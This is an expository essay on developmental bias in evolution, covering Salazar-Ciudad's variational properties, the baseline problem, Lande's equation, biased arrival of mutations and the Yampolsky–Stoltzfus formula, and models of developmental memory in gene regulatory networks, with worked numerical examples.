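Salazar-Ciudad proposes describing an embryo by the forms it can produce. The variational properties of a developmental mechanism are the set of forms it can produce through IS-mutations or changes in the environment. T-mutations turn it into a different mechanism with its own variational properties. For the folding sheet, the set contains folds of different depths that flatten out at different rates, and we can define it without an isotropic cloud.

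The concept also leaves out whether a form is useful, unlike evolvability, which often means the capacity to generate adaptive variation. Which variants are adaptive depends on the environment, so a biologist can't tell how evolvable an embryo is by studying it alone. But Salazar-Ciudad does not insist on his term. He thinks biologists could say "development" where they now say "developmental bias", and that someone who believes an embryo cannot produce a certain form can just say so.

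He expects the change to affect research as well as vocabulary. Biologists would ask how different kinds of development lead to different variation, rather than whether development constrains evolution. For instance, he and a colleague built a computer model of tooth development that reproduced the variation in three-dimensional tooth shape within a natural population. They used it to infer which interactions between cells or genes caused that variation. A later study with the model suggested that the relation between genes and tooth shape is so complex that teeth can adapt only if many different shapes are equally fit.

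*Color patterns as a model for connecting developmental mechanisms to phenotypic evolution* describes a similar exchange between the two fields. A developmental biologist can use the diversity of animal colour patterns as a clue to how the patterns form, and an evolutionary biologist can use knowledge of how they form to predict how they can vary. Salazar-Ciudad also reinterprets a butterfly breeding experiment in which wings responded readily to selection. The experimenters took this to mean there was no constraint, but he points out that development had supplied the variation that made the response possible.

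Biologists could also use variational properties to study selection. If a population contains only a small fraction of the forms that its developmental mechanism can produce, then selection has been strict or random drift has been important. Salazar-Ciudad admits that biologists don't yet understand development well enough for this. Because a rare form may be missing from a sample by chance, they would also need to know how often each form arises, and the frequencies would almost certainly be unequal. Such inequality is most of what people mean by "bias", though the word also suggests that the frequencies should have been equal.

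### Two attempts to keep a general concept

Brigandt offers a different reason for keeping such terms. He argues that concepts like developmental constraint and evolvability matter less for classifying or explaining natural phenomena than for setting explanatory agendas. In the 1980s, the concept of constraint coordinated the work of palaeontologists, morphologists and evolutionary biologists interested in development, who did not yet have a clear discipline of their own. The concept of developmental bias can be useful in the same way, even without a single definition that fits every trait in every group of organisms, provided that it gets researchers from different fields to work on why variation is distributed as it is.

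This is a good reason to keep the word, but it does not answer Salazar-Ciudad, who thinks the word sets the wrong agenda. Infinitely many forms don't exist, and he sees no point in asking why a particular one is missing unless there was reason to expect it. A shared agenda also doesn't help when two researchers disagree about how strong a bias is, because they may be measuring it from different baselines.

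Ramsey and Villegas wanted a neutral term that covers both constraint and drive but still names a cause. They chose "developmental channeling", which they define as the courses that an individual organism's development can take, together with the probability of each. Salazar-Ciudad's set of forms does not explicitly include probabilities. Channeling contributes to what they call evolutionary dappling, the uneven filling of the space of possible forms, with species crowded into some regions and absent from others.

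Ramsey and Villegas model the connection between channeling and evolution on natural selection. An organism that is equally likely to leave one or two offspring has a fitness of 1.5, but adaptation requires a population whose members differ in fitness and pass those differences on. Channeling is likewise a property of individuals that affects evolution only through a population. Its effect depends on which forms the members tend to develop and how their offspring inherit these tendencies. Ramsey and Villegas don't claim that channeling is the only cause of dappling, since selection and drift can also empty parts of the space.

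Ramsey and Villegas's main example is the number of limbs in vertebrates. All known species have none, two or four, although six might well be useful to a naked mole-rat in its tunnels. They cite a theory that vertebrate embryos can form limbs in front of the gut or behind it, but not alongside it. If this is right, development never produces six-limbed mole-rats, so their absence isn't due to selection.

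However, Ramsey and Villegas also suggest that an extra pair of limbs may be unable to develop without disrupting the rest of the animal. This sounds more like internal selection against embryos that start to develop six limbs. As with the missing even numbers of leg pairs in centipedes, the gap alone does not show whether developmental bias or internal selection caused it.

Ramsey and Villegas compare the limits on development to the rules of chess, which allow players to reach only some of the possible arrangements of the pieces. White has 20 legal first moves, but they point out that counting the illegal ones requires first deciding what else White might do. If White can move any of its pieces to any empty square, there are 512 possible moves, or about 25 illegal ones for every legal one. If White can also take any black piece, there are 768 possible moves and the ratio rises to about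 37 to one, although the rules of chess haven't changed. Channeling can be described without a baseline, but dappling has the same problem as the chess example. "Uneven filling" means uneven compared with a fully and evenly filled space, and the size of the gaps depends on which forms the biologist includes in that space.

### Naming the comparison

A more modest fix is to keep the word "bias" but always name the comparison. If 40 per cent of the new variants in a species have form A, whether development is biased towards A depends on what we compare the species with.

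| Comparison | Frequency of A in the comparison | Description of the species |
|---|---|---|
| Four equally likely variants | 25 per cent | drive towards A |
| A related species | 60 per cent | constraint against A |
| The same species with one gene disabled | 40 per cent | no bias due to that gene |

All three descriptions can be true at once. Biologists can make the comparisons with a related species and a disabled gene experimentally. According to *The logic of monsters*, they can compare developmental processes with one another, but no experiment can show what variation would look like without the influence of development.

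The development of one species can be biased compared with that of others. For example, Ramsey and Villegas note that the front and hind limbs of bats develop fairly independently, as they do in humans but not in most other mammals, so new combinations of genes can slightly alter the wings without altering the legs. One can therefore say that bat development favours separate changes to front and hind limbs, compared with that of most other mammals. *Mechanistic constraint and evolutionary history matter for the origin of innovation*, a review of animal communication, likewise recommends studying constraints on behaviour across species rather than within a single one.

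A biologist can also compare a developmental system with an altered version of itself. *The logic of monsters* describes gastruloids, clumps of stem cells that imitate parts of an early embryo in a dish. If researchers add a gel at the right time, one similar to the material that normally surrounds cells, the clumps form a neural tube and the blocks of tissue that would later give rise to the spine and its muscles. By comparing them with the same clumps grown without the gel, researchers can trace the difference to a particular part of the cells' surroundings.

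Using all possible forms as the baseline is harder, because someone has to list them. *Replaying the tape of life in the twenty-first century* describes several ways to do this. Researchers can go through all possible DNA sequences, but so far they have done so only for extremely simple traits that depend directly on a single gene. They can also combine the features of different organisms, extend a measurement such as the number of arms beyond its observed range, or borrow from non-living objects, for example by imagining animals with wheels. All of these methods start from the world we know, so the list may reflect the limits of our imagination as much as the limits on how embryos can develop.

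In *Reply to Ocklenburg and Mundorf*, Johnston, Dingle and colleagues accept that anyone who claims a bias must say what could have happened but did not. They therefore concentrated on relatively simple systems, where it might be possible to say this. Computer models can also make the baseline explicit. In the model of gene regulation in *An End to Endless Forms*, interactions between genes hide a large fraction of the space of phenotypes. That fraction is well defined because the model defines the whole space, but the fraction hidden in real animals may differ.

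We can still say that development directs evolution if we specify what we are comparing. For example, two species might live in the same surroundings, where long thin limbs are the fittest. In one species, longer limbs are nearly always thicker too, while in the other, length and width vary independently. If the first evolves long thick limbs and the second long thin ones, and the two are otherwise alike, the difference in direction is due to development. This comparison doesn't require a hypothetical embryo that varies in every direction.

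It is harder to defend the broader claim that development itself pushes evolution in some direction, or Arthur's view that it is an "equal partner" of selection. Biologists can measure a variant's advantage against rival variants in the same population. Development as a whole has no such rivals, so biologists have no baseline for measuring how strongly it pushes evolution.

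## How biased variation changes the direction of evolution

A population can adapt through variants that some of its members already carry or through new mutations, and biased variation can change the direction of evolution in both cases. If the variants are already present, the response to selection depends on which traits vary together. Adaptation through new mutations depends largely on which useful variant arises first.

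### Selection on traits that vary together

In 1979 the evolutionary biologist Russell Lande published an equation for the change in a population's average traits over one generation:

Δz = Gβ

Δz is the change in the averages. β is the selection gradient, which points in the direction in which fitness rises fastest and is longer when selection is stronger. G is a table of the traits' heritable variances and covariances. A variance measures how much one trait varies, and a covariance measures how far two traits vary together. (When gradient descent trains a neural network, the network's outputs change according to an equation of much the same form.)

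For limb length and width, the equation amounts to two sums:

change in length = (variance of length × selection on length) + (covariance × selection on width)

change in width = (covariance × selection on length) + (variance of width × selection on width)

Suppose both variances are 1 and the covariance is 0.8, so animals with genes for longer limbs usually have genes for thicker limbs too. If selection favours longer and thicker limbs equally, β is (1, 1) and each trait changes by 1 + 0.8 = 1.8. If it favours longer and thinner limbs, β is (1, −1), so length changes by 1 − 0.8 = 0.2 and width by −0.2. Selection is as strong as before, but the response is a ninth as large. If selection favours length alone, length still increases by 1, but width also increases by 0.8, even though width doesn't affect fitness.

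The table compares this population with two others that have the same variances but a different covariance. Real selection is usually much weaker than in these examples, but the proportions would be the same.

| Selection favours | β | Response, covariance 0 | Response, covariance 0.8 | Response, covariance 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| longer and thicker limbs | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | (1.8, 1.8) | (2, 2) |
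| longer and thinner limbs | (1, −1) | (1, −1) | (0.2, −0.2) | (0, 0) |
| longer limbs only | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 0.8) | (1, 1) |

Compared with a covariance of zero, a covariance of 0.8 speeds up evolution towards longer and thicker limbs and slows it down towards longer and thinner ones. Arthur would call the first effect drive and the second constraint. But whether there is any drive depends on the baseline. An uncorrelated population with variances of 1.8 would respond by 1.8 in either direction, and compared with that, the covariance of 0.8 only slows evolution down.

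With a covariance of 1, selection for longer and thinner limbs produces no response, even though length and width each have a variance of 1. This absolute constraint lasts until a new mutation changes length and width in some other proportion.

### The route and the destination

Biologists picture fitness as height on a landscape where each location is a combination of trait values. Arnold, Pfrender and Jones (2001), in *The adaptive landscape as a conceptual bridge between micro- and macroevolution*, explain that a population's average traits tend to move uphill, but generally not by the steepest route. The path curves unless one of the axes of the population's genetic variation lines up with an axis of the landscape, and so with the selection gradient.

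For example, suppose that fitness has a single peak, 10 units from the current average length and at the current average width. The selection gradient always points at the peak, its magnitude is a tenth of the remaining distance, and G stays the same. Applying Lande's equation repeatedly then gives these average lengths and widths.

| Generation | Covariance 0 | Covariance 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
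| 1 | (1.0, 0) | (1.0, 0.8) |
| 10 | (6.5, 0) | (5.2, 3.4) |
| 50 | (9.9, 0) | (8.2, 1.8) |
| 200 | (10.0, 0) | (9.9, 0.1) |

The correlated population first evolves limbs that are too thick. After about 13 generations, selection for thinner limbs outweighs the side effect of selection for longer ones, and width slowly returns to its starting value. Both populations reach the same peak, but the correlated one takes a longer path and far more time.

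The two populations reach the same peak because both have some variation in every direction. As long as that is true, a population can stop only where the selection gradient is zero, which on this landscape is the peak. With a covariance of 1, the population could move only along the line of longer and thicker limbs. It would stop at (5, 5), the fittest point on that line, even though fitness would still rise in another direction.

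Uneven variation leaves the end point unchanged only if the peak does not move. Arnold and colleagues emphasise that real peaks often move, such as when the climate changes steadily over many generations. Suppose the best limb becomes 0.1 units longer and 0.1 units thinner each generation. If length and thickness have a covariance of 0.8, the population ends up trailing the peak by 5 units in each trait, compared with 1 unit if the traits are uncorrelated. If the peak moves towards longer and thicker limbs instead, the correlated population trails it by only about 0.6 units. Uneven variation can therefore have a lasting effect on how well adapted a population is, even on a landscape with a single peak.

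Bias can also determine which of several peaks a population climbs. Suppose there are two equally high peaks, one for long thick limbs at (5, 5) and one for long thin limbs at (5, −5). A population that starts at (0, 0) is equally far from both, so the selection gradient points between them, towards longer limbs of the same width. If the traits are uncorrelated, the population first moves between the peaks, and small chance events determine which one it climbs. With a covariance of 0.8, its first step also makes the limbs thicker, which brings it closer to the peak for long thick limbs. It may climb that peak even if the other is slightly higher. This is a simple case of Arthur's claim that the interaction of bias and selection, rather than either alone, determines the direction of evolution.

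### Genetic lines of least resistance

In 1996 the evolutionary biologist Dolph Schluter proposed that populations tend to diverge along "genetic lines of least resistance". A population's line of least resistance is the direction in which it has the most heritable variation. Biologists call this direction g_max. In the limb example with a covariance of 0.8, it runs from short thin limbs to long thick ones. The variance is 1.8 along this line and 0.2 along the line at right angles to it, which *Impacts of genetic correlation on the independent evolution of body mass* calls the line of greatest resistance.

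Schluter studied three-spined sticklebacks, small fish that have repeatedly evolved different forms in different habitats. *Population Divergence along a Genetic Line of Least Resistance* summarises his finding that populations early in this process tended to evolve close to g_max rather than in the direction that would have increased fitness most. According to *Developmental bias as a cause and consequence of adaptive radiation and divergence*, g_max runs from slender fish in open water to deep-bodied fish near the bottom, so the ancestral population already varied along the axis that separated the later forms.

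A match between g_max and the direction of divergence doesn't prove that g_max redirected evolution. Arnold and colleagues show that populations also diverge mainly along g_max when there is no selection. Random drift then moves their averages apart, and the variance among those averages is proportional to G. With the limb matrix, that variance would be nine times as large along g_max as at right angles to it. Past selection may also have produced both the variation and the divergence.

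Another problem is that G changes. *Does phenotypic plasticity initiate developmental bias?* reports that predictions based on G often hold for only one generation. Yet most tests compare the divergence of several species with a single estimate of G. To avoid relying on one estimate, *Adaptive radiation along a deeply conserved genetic line of least resistance* looked for axes of variation shared by all the *Anolis* lizard species it studied.

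G is also only an indirect measure of developmental bias because, as Cai and colleagues explain, it reflects selection, drift and migration as well as how mutations affect development. They distinguish it from the M matrix, which records the variances and covariances that new mutations produce. M is closer to developmental bias, and in fruit-fly wings it predicts how species have diverged. But M also reflects differences in how often particular DNA mutations occur, regardless of how those mutations affect development.

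### The argument that mutation is too weak

Lande's equation starts from existing variation. Over longer periods, evolution also depends on new mutations. For most of the twentieth century, biologists had an argument that seemed conclusive that uneven mutation could not affect the direction of evolution.

The argument came from R. A. Fisher and J. B. S. Haldane, two of the founders of population genetics. Suppose mutation turns a normal gene into a harmful version at a rate u per generation, and selection removes carriers in proportion to their disadvantage s. In the simplest case, the harmful version settles at a frequency of about u/s. If one gene copy in 100,000 mutates each generation and the disadvantage is 1 per cent, that frequency is 0.00001/0.01, or one copy in a thousand. Mutation would have to be about a thousand times more frequent to match selection. In 1930 Fisher concluded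 that theories in which mutation directs the course of evolution "must be set aside".

Stoltzfus (2018) reports in *Understanding bias in the introduction of variation as an evolutionary cause* that Julian Huxley, Simpson and Mayr all later cited this result against the idea that internal causes could direct evolution. The 1985 paper that defined developmental constraint also mentioned it, but added only that it "deserves reexamination". Critics later complained that this paper had not explained how a bias in variation would affect evolution. Stoltzfus thinks its writers would have answered this objection if they had known of the mechanism he and Lev Yampolsky described in 2001.

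### Which variant arises first

Yampolsky and Stoltzfus (2001), in *Bias in the Introduction of Variation as an Orienting Factor in Evolution*, pointed out that Fisher and Haldane's argument assumes the competing variants are already present, in which case mutation can only slightly change their frequencies. But mutation also introduces new variants, and selection can't favour a variant until it exists.

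Even a useful new mutation usually disappears by chance, because at first it has only a few carriers, who may die early or leave no young. If its advantage is s, the probability that it escapes this and spreads to the whole population is about 2s. Now suppose there are two useful mutations, both so rare that one will normally have spread before the other gets a chance. The odds that the first mutation spreads before the second are

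(μ₁/μ₂) × (s₁/s₂)

where μ₁ and μ₂ are their mutation rates and s₁ and s₂ their advantages.

For example, variant A might arise once every 1,000 generations and raise fitness by 1 per cent, while variant B arises once every 10,000 generations and raises it by 5 per cent. Each new A has about a 2 per cent chance of spreading, so a successful A arises about once every 50,000 generations. Each new B has about a 10 per cent chance, so a successful B arises about once every 100,000 generations. A therefore spreads first in two cases out of three, although B is five times as advantageous. The formula gives the same 2-to-1 odds, since 10 × 1/5 = 2.

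In this formula, doubling a variant's mutation rate has the same effect as doubling its advantage. This gives a precise meaning to the idea that variation can matter as much as selection, though only under these conditions. The formula also avoids the baseline problem because it compares two particular variants with each other.

Stoltzfus checked the reasoning with simulations in which one variant had twice the advantage of the other but arose up to 1,000 times less often. In populations of 100 and 1,000, the outcomes closely followed the formula. He then varied the strength of selection 200-fold while keeping B's advantage in proportion to A's, and the odds hardly changed. If mutation and selection were opposing forces, stronger selection should have reduced the effect of mutation. Lower mutation rates also brought the results closer to the formula, the opposite of what we would expect if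 mutation mattered only when it was frequent.

Fisher and Haldane's calculation still holds, and mutation at ordinary rates cannot spread a harmful variant against selection. But if Yampolsky and Stoltzfus are right, Fisher and Haldane were wrong to conclude from this that mutation also cannot affect which of several useful variants spreads.

The formula gives the odds for a single step. If a later mutation can replace A with B and would still be advantageous, the population may eventually get B anyway. As with Lande's equation, the shape of the fitness landscape matters. In Stoltzfus's model of an evolving protein, mutation bias changed the path on a perfectly smooth landscape but not its end point. On rough landscapes, populations evolved to local peaks where the protein's composition reflected the bias. Stoltzfus quotes the biologist Jack King, who explained the effect in 1971. Six of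 the genetic code's three-letter codons stand for the amino acid serine, but only one stands for methionine. If either amino acid would improve a protein, serine is about six times as likely to spread. Once it has spread, methionine may no longer be an improvement.

### When both variants are present

The odds are very different if A and B are both established in the population. Suppose A starts out ten times as common as B because it arises ten times as often. If B's carriers leave about 4 per cent more offspring per generation than A's, B catches up after about 60 generations and is more than 200 times as common as A after 200. B wins almost every time, and starting out rarer delays it only slightly. In Stoltzfus's simulations, mutation bias had essentially no effect when each variant began at a frequency of only half a per cent.

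He compares the two situations to restaurants. At a buffet with five apple pies and one cherry pie, a customer who prefers cherry takes cherry, and would choose differently only if there were no cherry pie. At a sushi conveyor belt, where dishes pass one at a time, a customer who prefers tuna may still eat more salmon if salmon comes round five times as often.

Lande's equation is compatible with the buffet comparison because the equation predicts change over one generation, while the comparison concerns which variant is left at the end. When useful variants are already present, an uneven supply of variation can affect the route and speed of evolution, as it does in Lande's equation, but selection generally determines which variant prevails. If the population has to wait for useful variants to arise, uneven supply can also affect which one it ends up with, at least until a better one replaces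 it.

Most real populations are somewhere in between. In *Mutation bias and the predictability of evolution*, Cano, Gitschlag and colleagues define mutation supply as the population size multiplied by the mutation rate. They describe simulations of protein evolution in which the frequencies of adaptive changes were proportional to mutation rates when the supply was about one new mutation every 10,000 generations. As the supply grew, the influence of mutation rates declined and eventually vanished, with most of the decline between one mutation every hundred generations and one every generation.

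In organisms that reproduce asexually, the main reason for the decline is clonal interference. In a large population, other useful mutations arise in different individuals before the first has finished spreading. Without sex, these mutations can't combine in one descendant, so their carriers compete. According to *Clonal Interference, Multiple Mutations, and Adaptation in Large Asexual Populations* (2008), mutations with small benefits are more likely to lose this competition, so the ones that spread tend to have large benefits.

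*Evolution of Ivermectin Resistance in the Nematode Model Caenorhabditis elegans* reports a similar shift in simulations of worms becoming resistant to a drug. In populations of 200, every resistance mutation had a similar chance of taking over. In populations of 1,000 or 2,000, the mutations with larger effects usually took over.

The frequency of mutations can still affect adaptation in large populations. *Mutation bias can shape adaptation in large asexual populations experiencing clonal interference* (Gomez, Bertram and Masel, 2020) modelled two traits adapting at once, one with more frequent beneficial mutations and the other with more beneficial ones. The trait that would adapt faster on its own dominated, while adaptation in the other stalled. More frequent mutations could therefore make up for smaller benefits, even when variants were competing.

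### Svensson and Berger's objection

Svensson and Berger (2019), in *The Role of Mutation Bias in Adaptive Evolution*, found little support for mutation bias as an independent force in adaptive evolution. They accepted that it can interact with selection in small populations with little existing variation, which they considered entirely consistent with standard theory. They warned that selection can shape the effects of mutations over time, so mutation may appear to direct evolution when earlier selection is responsible.

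Erik Svensson repeated and extended the criticism in a 2022 commentary. He thought mutation bias was unlikely to "overpower selection" unless, for example, mutation rates were high, selection was weak or existing variation was limited. He also mentioned reciprocal sign epistasis, in which two mutations reverse each other's effects on fitness, as when each is useful alone but harmful alongside the other.

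Cano, Couce and colleagues replied in *Misrepresenting biases in arrival* that he had wrongly treated six conditions as necessary: small populations, weak selection, high mutation rates, extremely rare mutations, random drift and reciprocal sign epistasis. The simulations support them on most of these points. Mutation bias still influenced outcomes in populations much larger than 1,000 and under stronger selection, and models of a single adaptive step include no assumption about how mutations interact.

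They also rejected the idea that mutation bias must overpower selection. If A spreads before B has arisen, selection acts only on A and the original form, so the bias has not overcome any selection for B. This is a good answer to the claim about overpowering selection, but it partly concedes that mutation bias is not an independent force, since A spreads only because selection favours it. The formula multiplies the mutation rates by the advantages, so the odds depend on both.

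The critics have a stronger case on limited existing variation, which was not among the six conditions. Stoltzfus's own simulations show that mutation bias stops mattering if all the relevant variants are already common enough. The disagreement is therefore largely about how often natural populations have to wait for new mutations. Whether the mechanism counts as part of standard theory is less important. Its ingredients are old. Haldane published the 2s approximation in 1927, but he and Fisher still concluded that biased mutation could not direct evolution.

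### Experiments and surveys of mutation bias

Laboratory experiments show that mutation bias can change the outcome of adaptation. Cano, Gitschlag and their co-workers describe a 2021 study by Horton and colleagues of two strains of the bacterium *Pseudomonas fluorescens* that had lost the ability to swim. One strain regained it through the same mutation more than 95 per cent of the time, while the other regained it through mutations in various genes. The difference was due to a hotspot, a stretch of DNA where one mutation is unusually frequent. When the researchers removed the hotspot from one strain and built it into the other, without altering any protein, the strains swapped patterns. *Mutational hotspots lead to robust but suboptimal adaptive outcomes in certain environments* adds that a hotspot can speed up adaptation but hide slower routes to fitter forms.

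Under the formula, a stronger mutation bias should produce a proportionally stronger bias in what evolves. Cano and colleagues discuss a test of this with 284 cultures of *Pseudomonas aeruginosa* that evolved resistance to an antibiotic. Among 11 resistance mutations with known mutation rates, the rates varied 30-fold, but the expected chances of spreading varied only about twofold. How often a mutation evolved correlated with its mutation rate (0.67) but not with its advantage (−0.01). The two most frequent outcomes had only middling fitness. However, the sample of mutations was small, and selection had little room to make a difference because the advantages were all large and fairly similar.

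Gitschlag, Stoltzfus and McCandlish (2025), in *Molecular adaptation reflects taxon-specific mutational biases*, looked for the same relation across 14 species. They collected 5,488 adaptive changes in proteins and separate measurements of how often each type of DNA mutation arises in each species. On a logarithmic scale, a slope of 1 would mean that adaptation reflects mutation bias in full proportion, and a slope of 0 would mean that mutation bias has no reflection in adaptation. The slope was 0.71, with a 95 per cent interval of 0.63 to 0.83. At that slope, doubling the odds of a type of mutation multiplies its odds among adaptive changes by about 1.6.

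The result held when they left out each species in turn, and even when they assumed that up to 40 per cent of the supposedly adaptive changes were neutral. But most of the data came from laboratory evolution, where adaptation often depends on new mutations, so the study is strong evidence that the mechanism works in many species but weaker evidence that it is common in the wild. Stoltzfus describes an earlier survey of 231 adaptive changes that had evolved repeatedly in nature, in which the more frequent kind of DNA mutation was two to three times as common as expected. This suggests that adaptation in nature at least sometimes depends on new mutations.

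*Mutation-biased adaptation is consequential even in large bacterial populations*, a 2025 preprint, reports that the influence of mutation bias on adaptation can persist or even increase as populations grow, contrary to the usual view that it fades. The experiments and simulations used two strains of *Escherichia coli* in which different mutations are unusually frequent. The outcome depended mainly on how closely mutation bias and selection favoured the same changes. This is plausible, because competition should help a frequent mutation if it is also one of the fittest. However, when bias and selection favour the same changes, their contributions are harder to separate.

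A bias may also weaken its own effect over time, because a population gradually uses up the useful mutations that arise most often. Sane, Parveen and Agashe (2025), in *Mutation bias alters the distribution of fitness effects of mutations*, tested this in *E. coli*. Single-letter mutations are either transitions or transversions, and in *E. coli* about 54 per cent are transitions, compared with about 33 per cent if there were no bias. They made strains ranging from 97 per cent transitions to 98 per cent transversions. According to *Synthetic Approaches as Empirical Tools for Testing Evolutionary Theory*, strains that reversed the natural bias had access to a wider range of useful mutations, while those that exaggerated it had up to ten times fewer. A constant mutation bias therefore need not push evolution in one direction at a constant rate.

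### From mutation to development

All of these studies concern biases in how DNA mutates. Developmental bias can exist even if every DNA mutation is equally frequent, because development may turn many mutations into the same form. Stoltzfus argues that the formula still applies if μ stands for the total rate at which mutations produce a form. If four equally frequent mutations produce one form and only one produces a second form, the first will arise four times as often. If the two forms are equally advantageous and mutations are rare, the first should also be four times as likely to spread next.

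His simplest example is the genetic code, which he treats as a very basic kind of development that turns DNA into protein. The DNA word GAT stands for the amino acid aspartate. Either of two single-letter changes turns it into a word for glutamate (GAA or GAG), but only one turns it into a word for valine (GTT). If all three changes are equally frequent, glutamate arises twice as often as valine.

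The number of mutations that lead to a form also depends on where the population starts. Stoltzfus illustrates this with RNA, a molecule whose sequence determines the shape it folds into. Many sequences can fold into the same shape, and a population may drift among them without any change in fitness. Two other shapes may each have the same number of sequences, but if one is a single mutation away from many more of the sequences that fold into the current shape, the population is more likely to evolve that one.

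Limbs and wings are harder cases because biologists seldom know how many mutations lead to each form or how often those mutations arise. Many genes with small effects usually influence such traits, and populations often already vary in them, so Lande's equation may describe their evolution better than the formula for rare mutations. Cano and colleagues say that the practical importance of biased arrival is well established at the molecular level but largely unexplored at higher levels.

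## Bias that past selection has shaped

Lande's equation and the odds for new mutations both take the bias in variation as given. But development itself evolves, so past selection may have shaped that bias. In a 2018 review, Uller, Armin Moczek, Richard Watson, Paul Brakefield and Kevin Laland argued that selection can bias development towards variants that are likely to be useful, so it is not enough to treat developmental bias merely as a constraint on adaptation.

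### The argument of the 2018 review

The review is about gene regulatory networks. Many genes make proteins that turn the activity of other genes up or down, and the network is the set of these influences. Through these influences, a mutation in one gene may change several traits together, or none. *Synthetic circuits reveal how mechanisms of gene regulatory networks constrain evolution* describes an experiment with two artificial gene circuits in the bacterium *Escherichia coli*. Both circuits produced the same stripe of gene activity, but by different mechanisms, and mutations produced different new patterns in each. The variants therefore depended on the network as well as on the starting pattern.

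The connections also vary and can be inherited. Pavličev and Cheverud (2015) reviewed evidence that the effects of a gene variant on several traits can depend on other genes. The same variant may increase two traits in one individual, but increase one and reduce the other in another individual. Developmental bias can therefore evolve. If some connections lead to more offspring than others, selection changes the network, and this changes which variants later mutations produce.

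So far the argument is hard to dispute, but it doesn't show that the evolved bias will help. Watson, Mills and colleagues acknowledge in *Evolutionary Connectionism* (2015) that a network might seem just as likely to hinder later adaptation as to help it. The case for a helpful bias rests mainly on computer models.

The review calls the choice between developmental bias and natural selection a "false dichotomy", because bias can evolve through selection and the two jointly influence what evolves next. Suppose a lineage evolved long thick limbs because its embryos rarely produced long thin ones. If earlier selection caused that rarity, bias and selection both explain the limbs. Biologists can still separate the effects of bias and selection over a short period by comparing populations that differ only in their networks, however those networks arose.

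### A network with four traits

Watson, Wagner and colleagues (2014), in *The Evolution of Phenotypic Correlations and "Developmental Memory"*, modelled an organism as a list of traits that influence one another during development. With the values in a preprint by Kouvaris, Clune and colleagues (2015), *How Evolution Learns to Generalise*, the equation for one step of development is

pᵢ(t+1) = pᵢ(t) + tanh(0.5 × Σⱼ bᵢⱼpⱼ(t)) − 0.2pᵢ(t)

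Here pᵢ(t) is the value of trait i at step t, and bᵢⱼ is how strongly trait j influences trait i. The function tanh keeps the combined influence of all traits between −1 and 1. The last term removes a fifth of the trait's value at each step, much as cells break down their proteins. After ten steps the organism is an adult, and its fitness depends on how closely it matches a target, the form the current environment favours.

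Genes determine the starting values of the traits and the interactions between them. Mutations change the starting values much faster than they change the interactions. A mutation of either kind spreads only if it raises fitness in the current environment.

For example, let the four traits be the lengths of an animal's four legs, where +1 is long and −1 is short. The environment alternates between favouring four long legs and favouring long front legs with short hind legs.

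When long hind legs are best, selection soon makes the starting values of both hind legs positive. A positive interaction between the two legs then lengthens both, so mutations that strengthen it spread. When short hind legs are best, both starting values become negative and the same interaction shortens both legs, so it is useful in both environments. A positive interaction between a front leg and a hind leg is useful only in the first environment, because in the second the short hind legs would also shorten the front ones.

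The direction of selection on each interaction can be found by multiplying the two target values.

| Pair of legs | Four long legs | Long front, short hind | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| both front legs | +1 | +1 | 1 |
| both hind legs | +1 | +1 | 1 |
| one front and one hind leg | +1 | −1 | 0 |

This calculation is a form of Hebb's rule, which the psychologist Donald Hebb proposed for connections between brain cells. People often summarise the rule as "neurons that fire together wire together". According to Watson and his colleagues, selection changes the interactions between genes in the same way.

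Suppose the interactions have reached these averages and each leg also reinforces its own value with a strength of 1. An embryo with mismatched starting values then develops as follows.

| Step | Left front | Right front | Left hind | Right hind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.8 | −0.2 | −0.6 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 1.2 | 0.6 | −0.8 | −0.2 |
| 10 | 4.3 | 4.2 | −4.0 | −3.9 |

The front legs start with a positive sum, so both become long, and the hind legs start with a negative sum, so both become short. The adult has one of the two forms that selection favoured in the past, even though the embryo had neither.

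Without interactions, the signs would never change, and embryos with random starting values would produce each of the 16 combinations of long and short legs about 6 per cent of the time. With the evolved interactions, four symmetrical forms each make up about a quarter of the adults, and the 12 lopsided forms almost disappear. In Arthur's terms, this is drive towards the symmetrical forms and constraint against the others. The favoured forms include both past targets, and a fixed constraint would not explain this match with past environments. This is why, according to the review, the idea of constraint is not enough.

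The other two symmetrical forms are new. One has four short legs, and the other has short front legs and long hind legs, like a kangaroo. But they are the opposites of the past targets, and under the equation the opposite of a stable form is always stable too. Kouvaris and colleagues therefore don't count such opposites as interesting new forms.

Mutations in this network also have uneven effects. If the hind legs start at −0.30 and 0.25, their sum is negative and both end up short. A mutation that raises the second value by 0.1 makes the sum positive, so both end up long. If the legs start at −0.8 and −0.7, the same mutation hardly affects the adult. The biologists Marc Kirschner and John Gerhart use the term "facilitated variation" for the idea that development can direct variation so that useful forms are easier to reach.

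Interactions between genes correspond to a neural network's parameters, and selection corresponds to the training that changes them. The evolved bias is therefore closer to what a trained network has learned from its data than to the implicit bias of gradient descent.

### From past forms to new ones

A network with developmental memory can produce several forms that were fit in the past, sometimes from an embryo that only partly resembles one of them. *Reimplementation of "The Evolution of Phenotypic Correlations and Developmental Memory"*, an independent check of the 2014 paper, describes an experiment whose targets were portraits of Darwin and Hebb, each with 1,764 pixels that served as traits. After evolution, a few correct pixels in the embryo were enough for development to complete the portrait. Without the function that limits the interactions, the network tends to produce an average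 of the past targets instead, even if that average is unfit.

The reimplementation reproduced these results, but they depended on the targets. Shifting one portrait sideways by two pixels made recall noisy, and most random embryos developed into the other portrait. In tests with 16 traits, random embryos developed into a past target or its opposite 96 per cent of the time with three targets, but only 2 per cent of the time with four. Each result was an average of three runs, so the exact limit on the number of targets is uncertain.

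Being able to recreate past forms doesn't necessarily help in a new environment. In the published version of *How evolution learns to generalise*, Kouvaris, Clune and colleagues (2017) tested whether networks could also produce useful forms that selection had never favoured. Their organisms had 16 traits in four groups of four, drawn as insects with features such as wings and antennae. Each group had two useful states, which combined to give eight targets, not counting opposites. The organisms evolved under selection for only three of the eight.

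Grouping traits in this way can make useful forms far more common. Sixteen independent traits with two states each have 65,536 combinations, whereas four groups with two states each have 16. If all combinations are equally likely, the chance of producing a particular target rises from 1 in 65,536 to 1 in 16. Removing a few thousand useless forms at random from the original 65,536 would hardly change the chance.

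The researchers kept the evolved interactions fixed, gave the embryos random starting values and counted the resulting adults. Over 24 million generations in total, the outcome depended on how often the environment changed.

| Generations between changes | Forms that development produced |
|---|---|
| 2 | one compromise form, which was never a target |
| 40,000 | all three past targets, and more rarely three new forms from the family |
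| 2 million | the first two targets |
| 4 million | the first target only |

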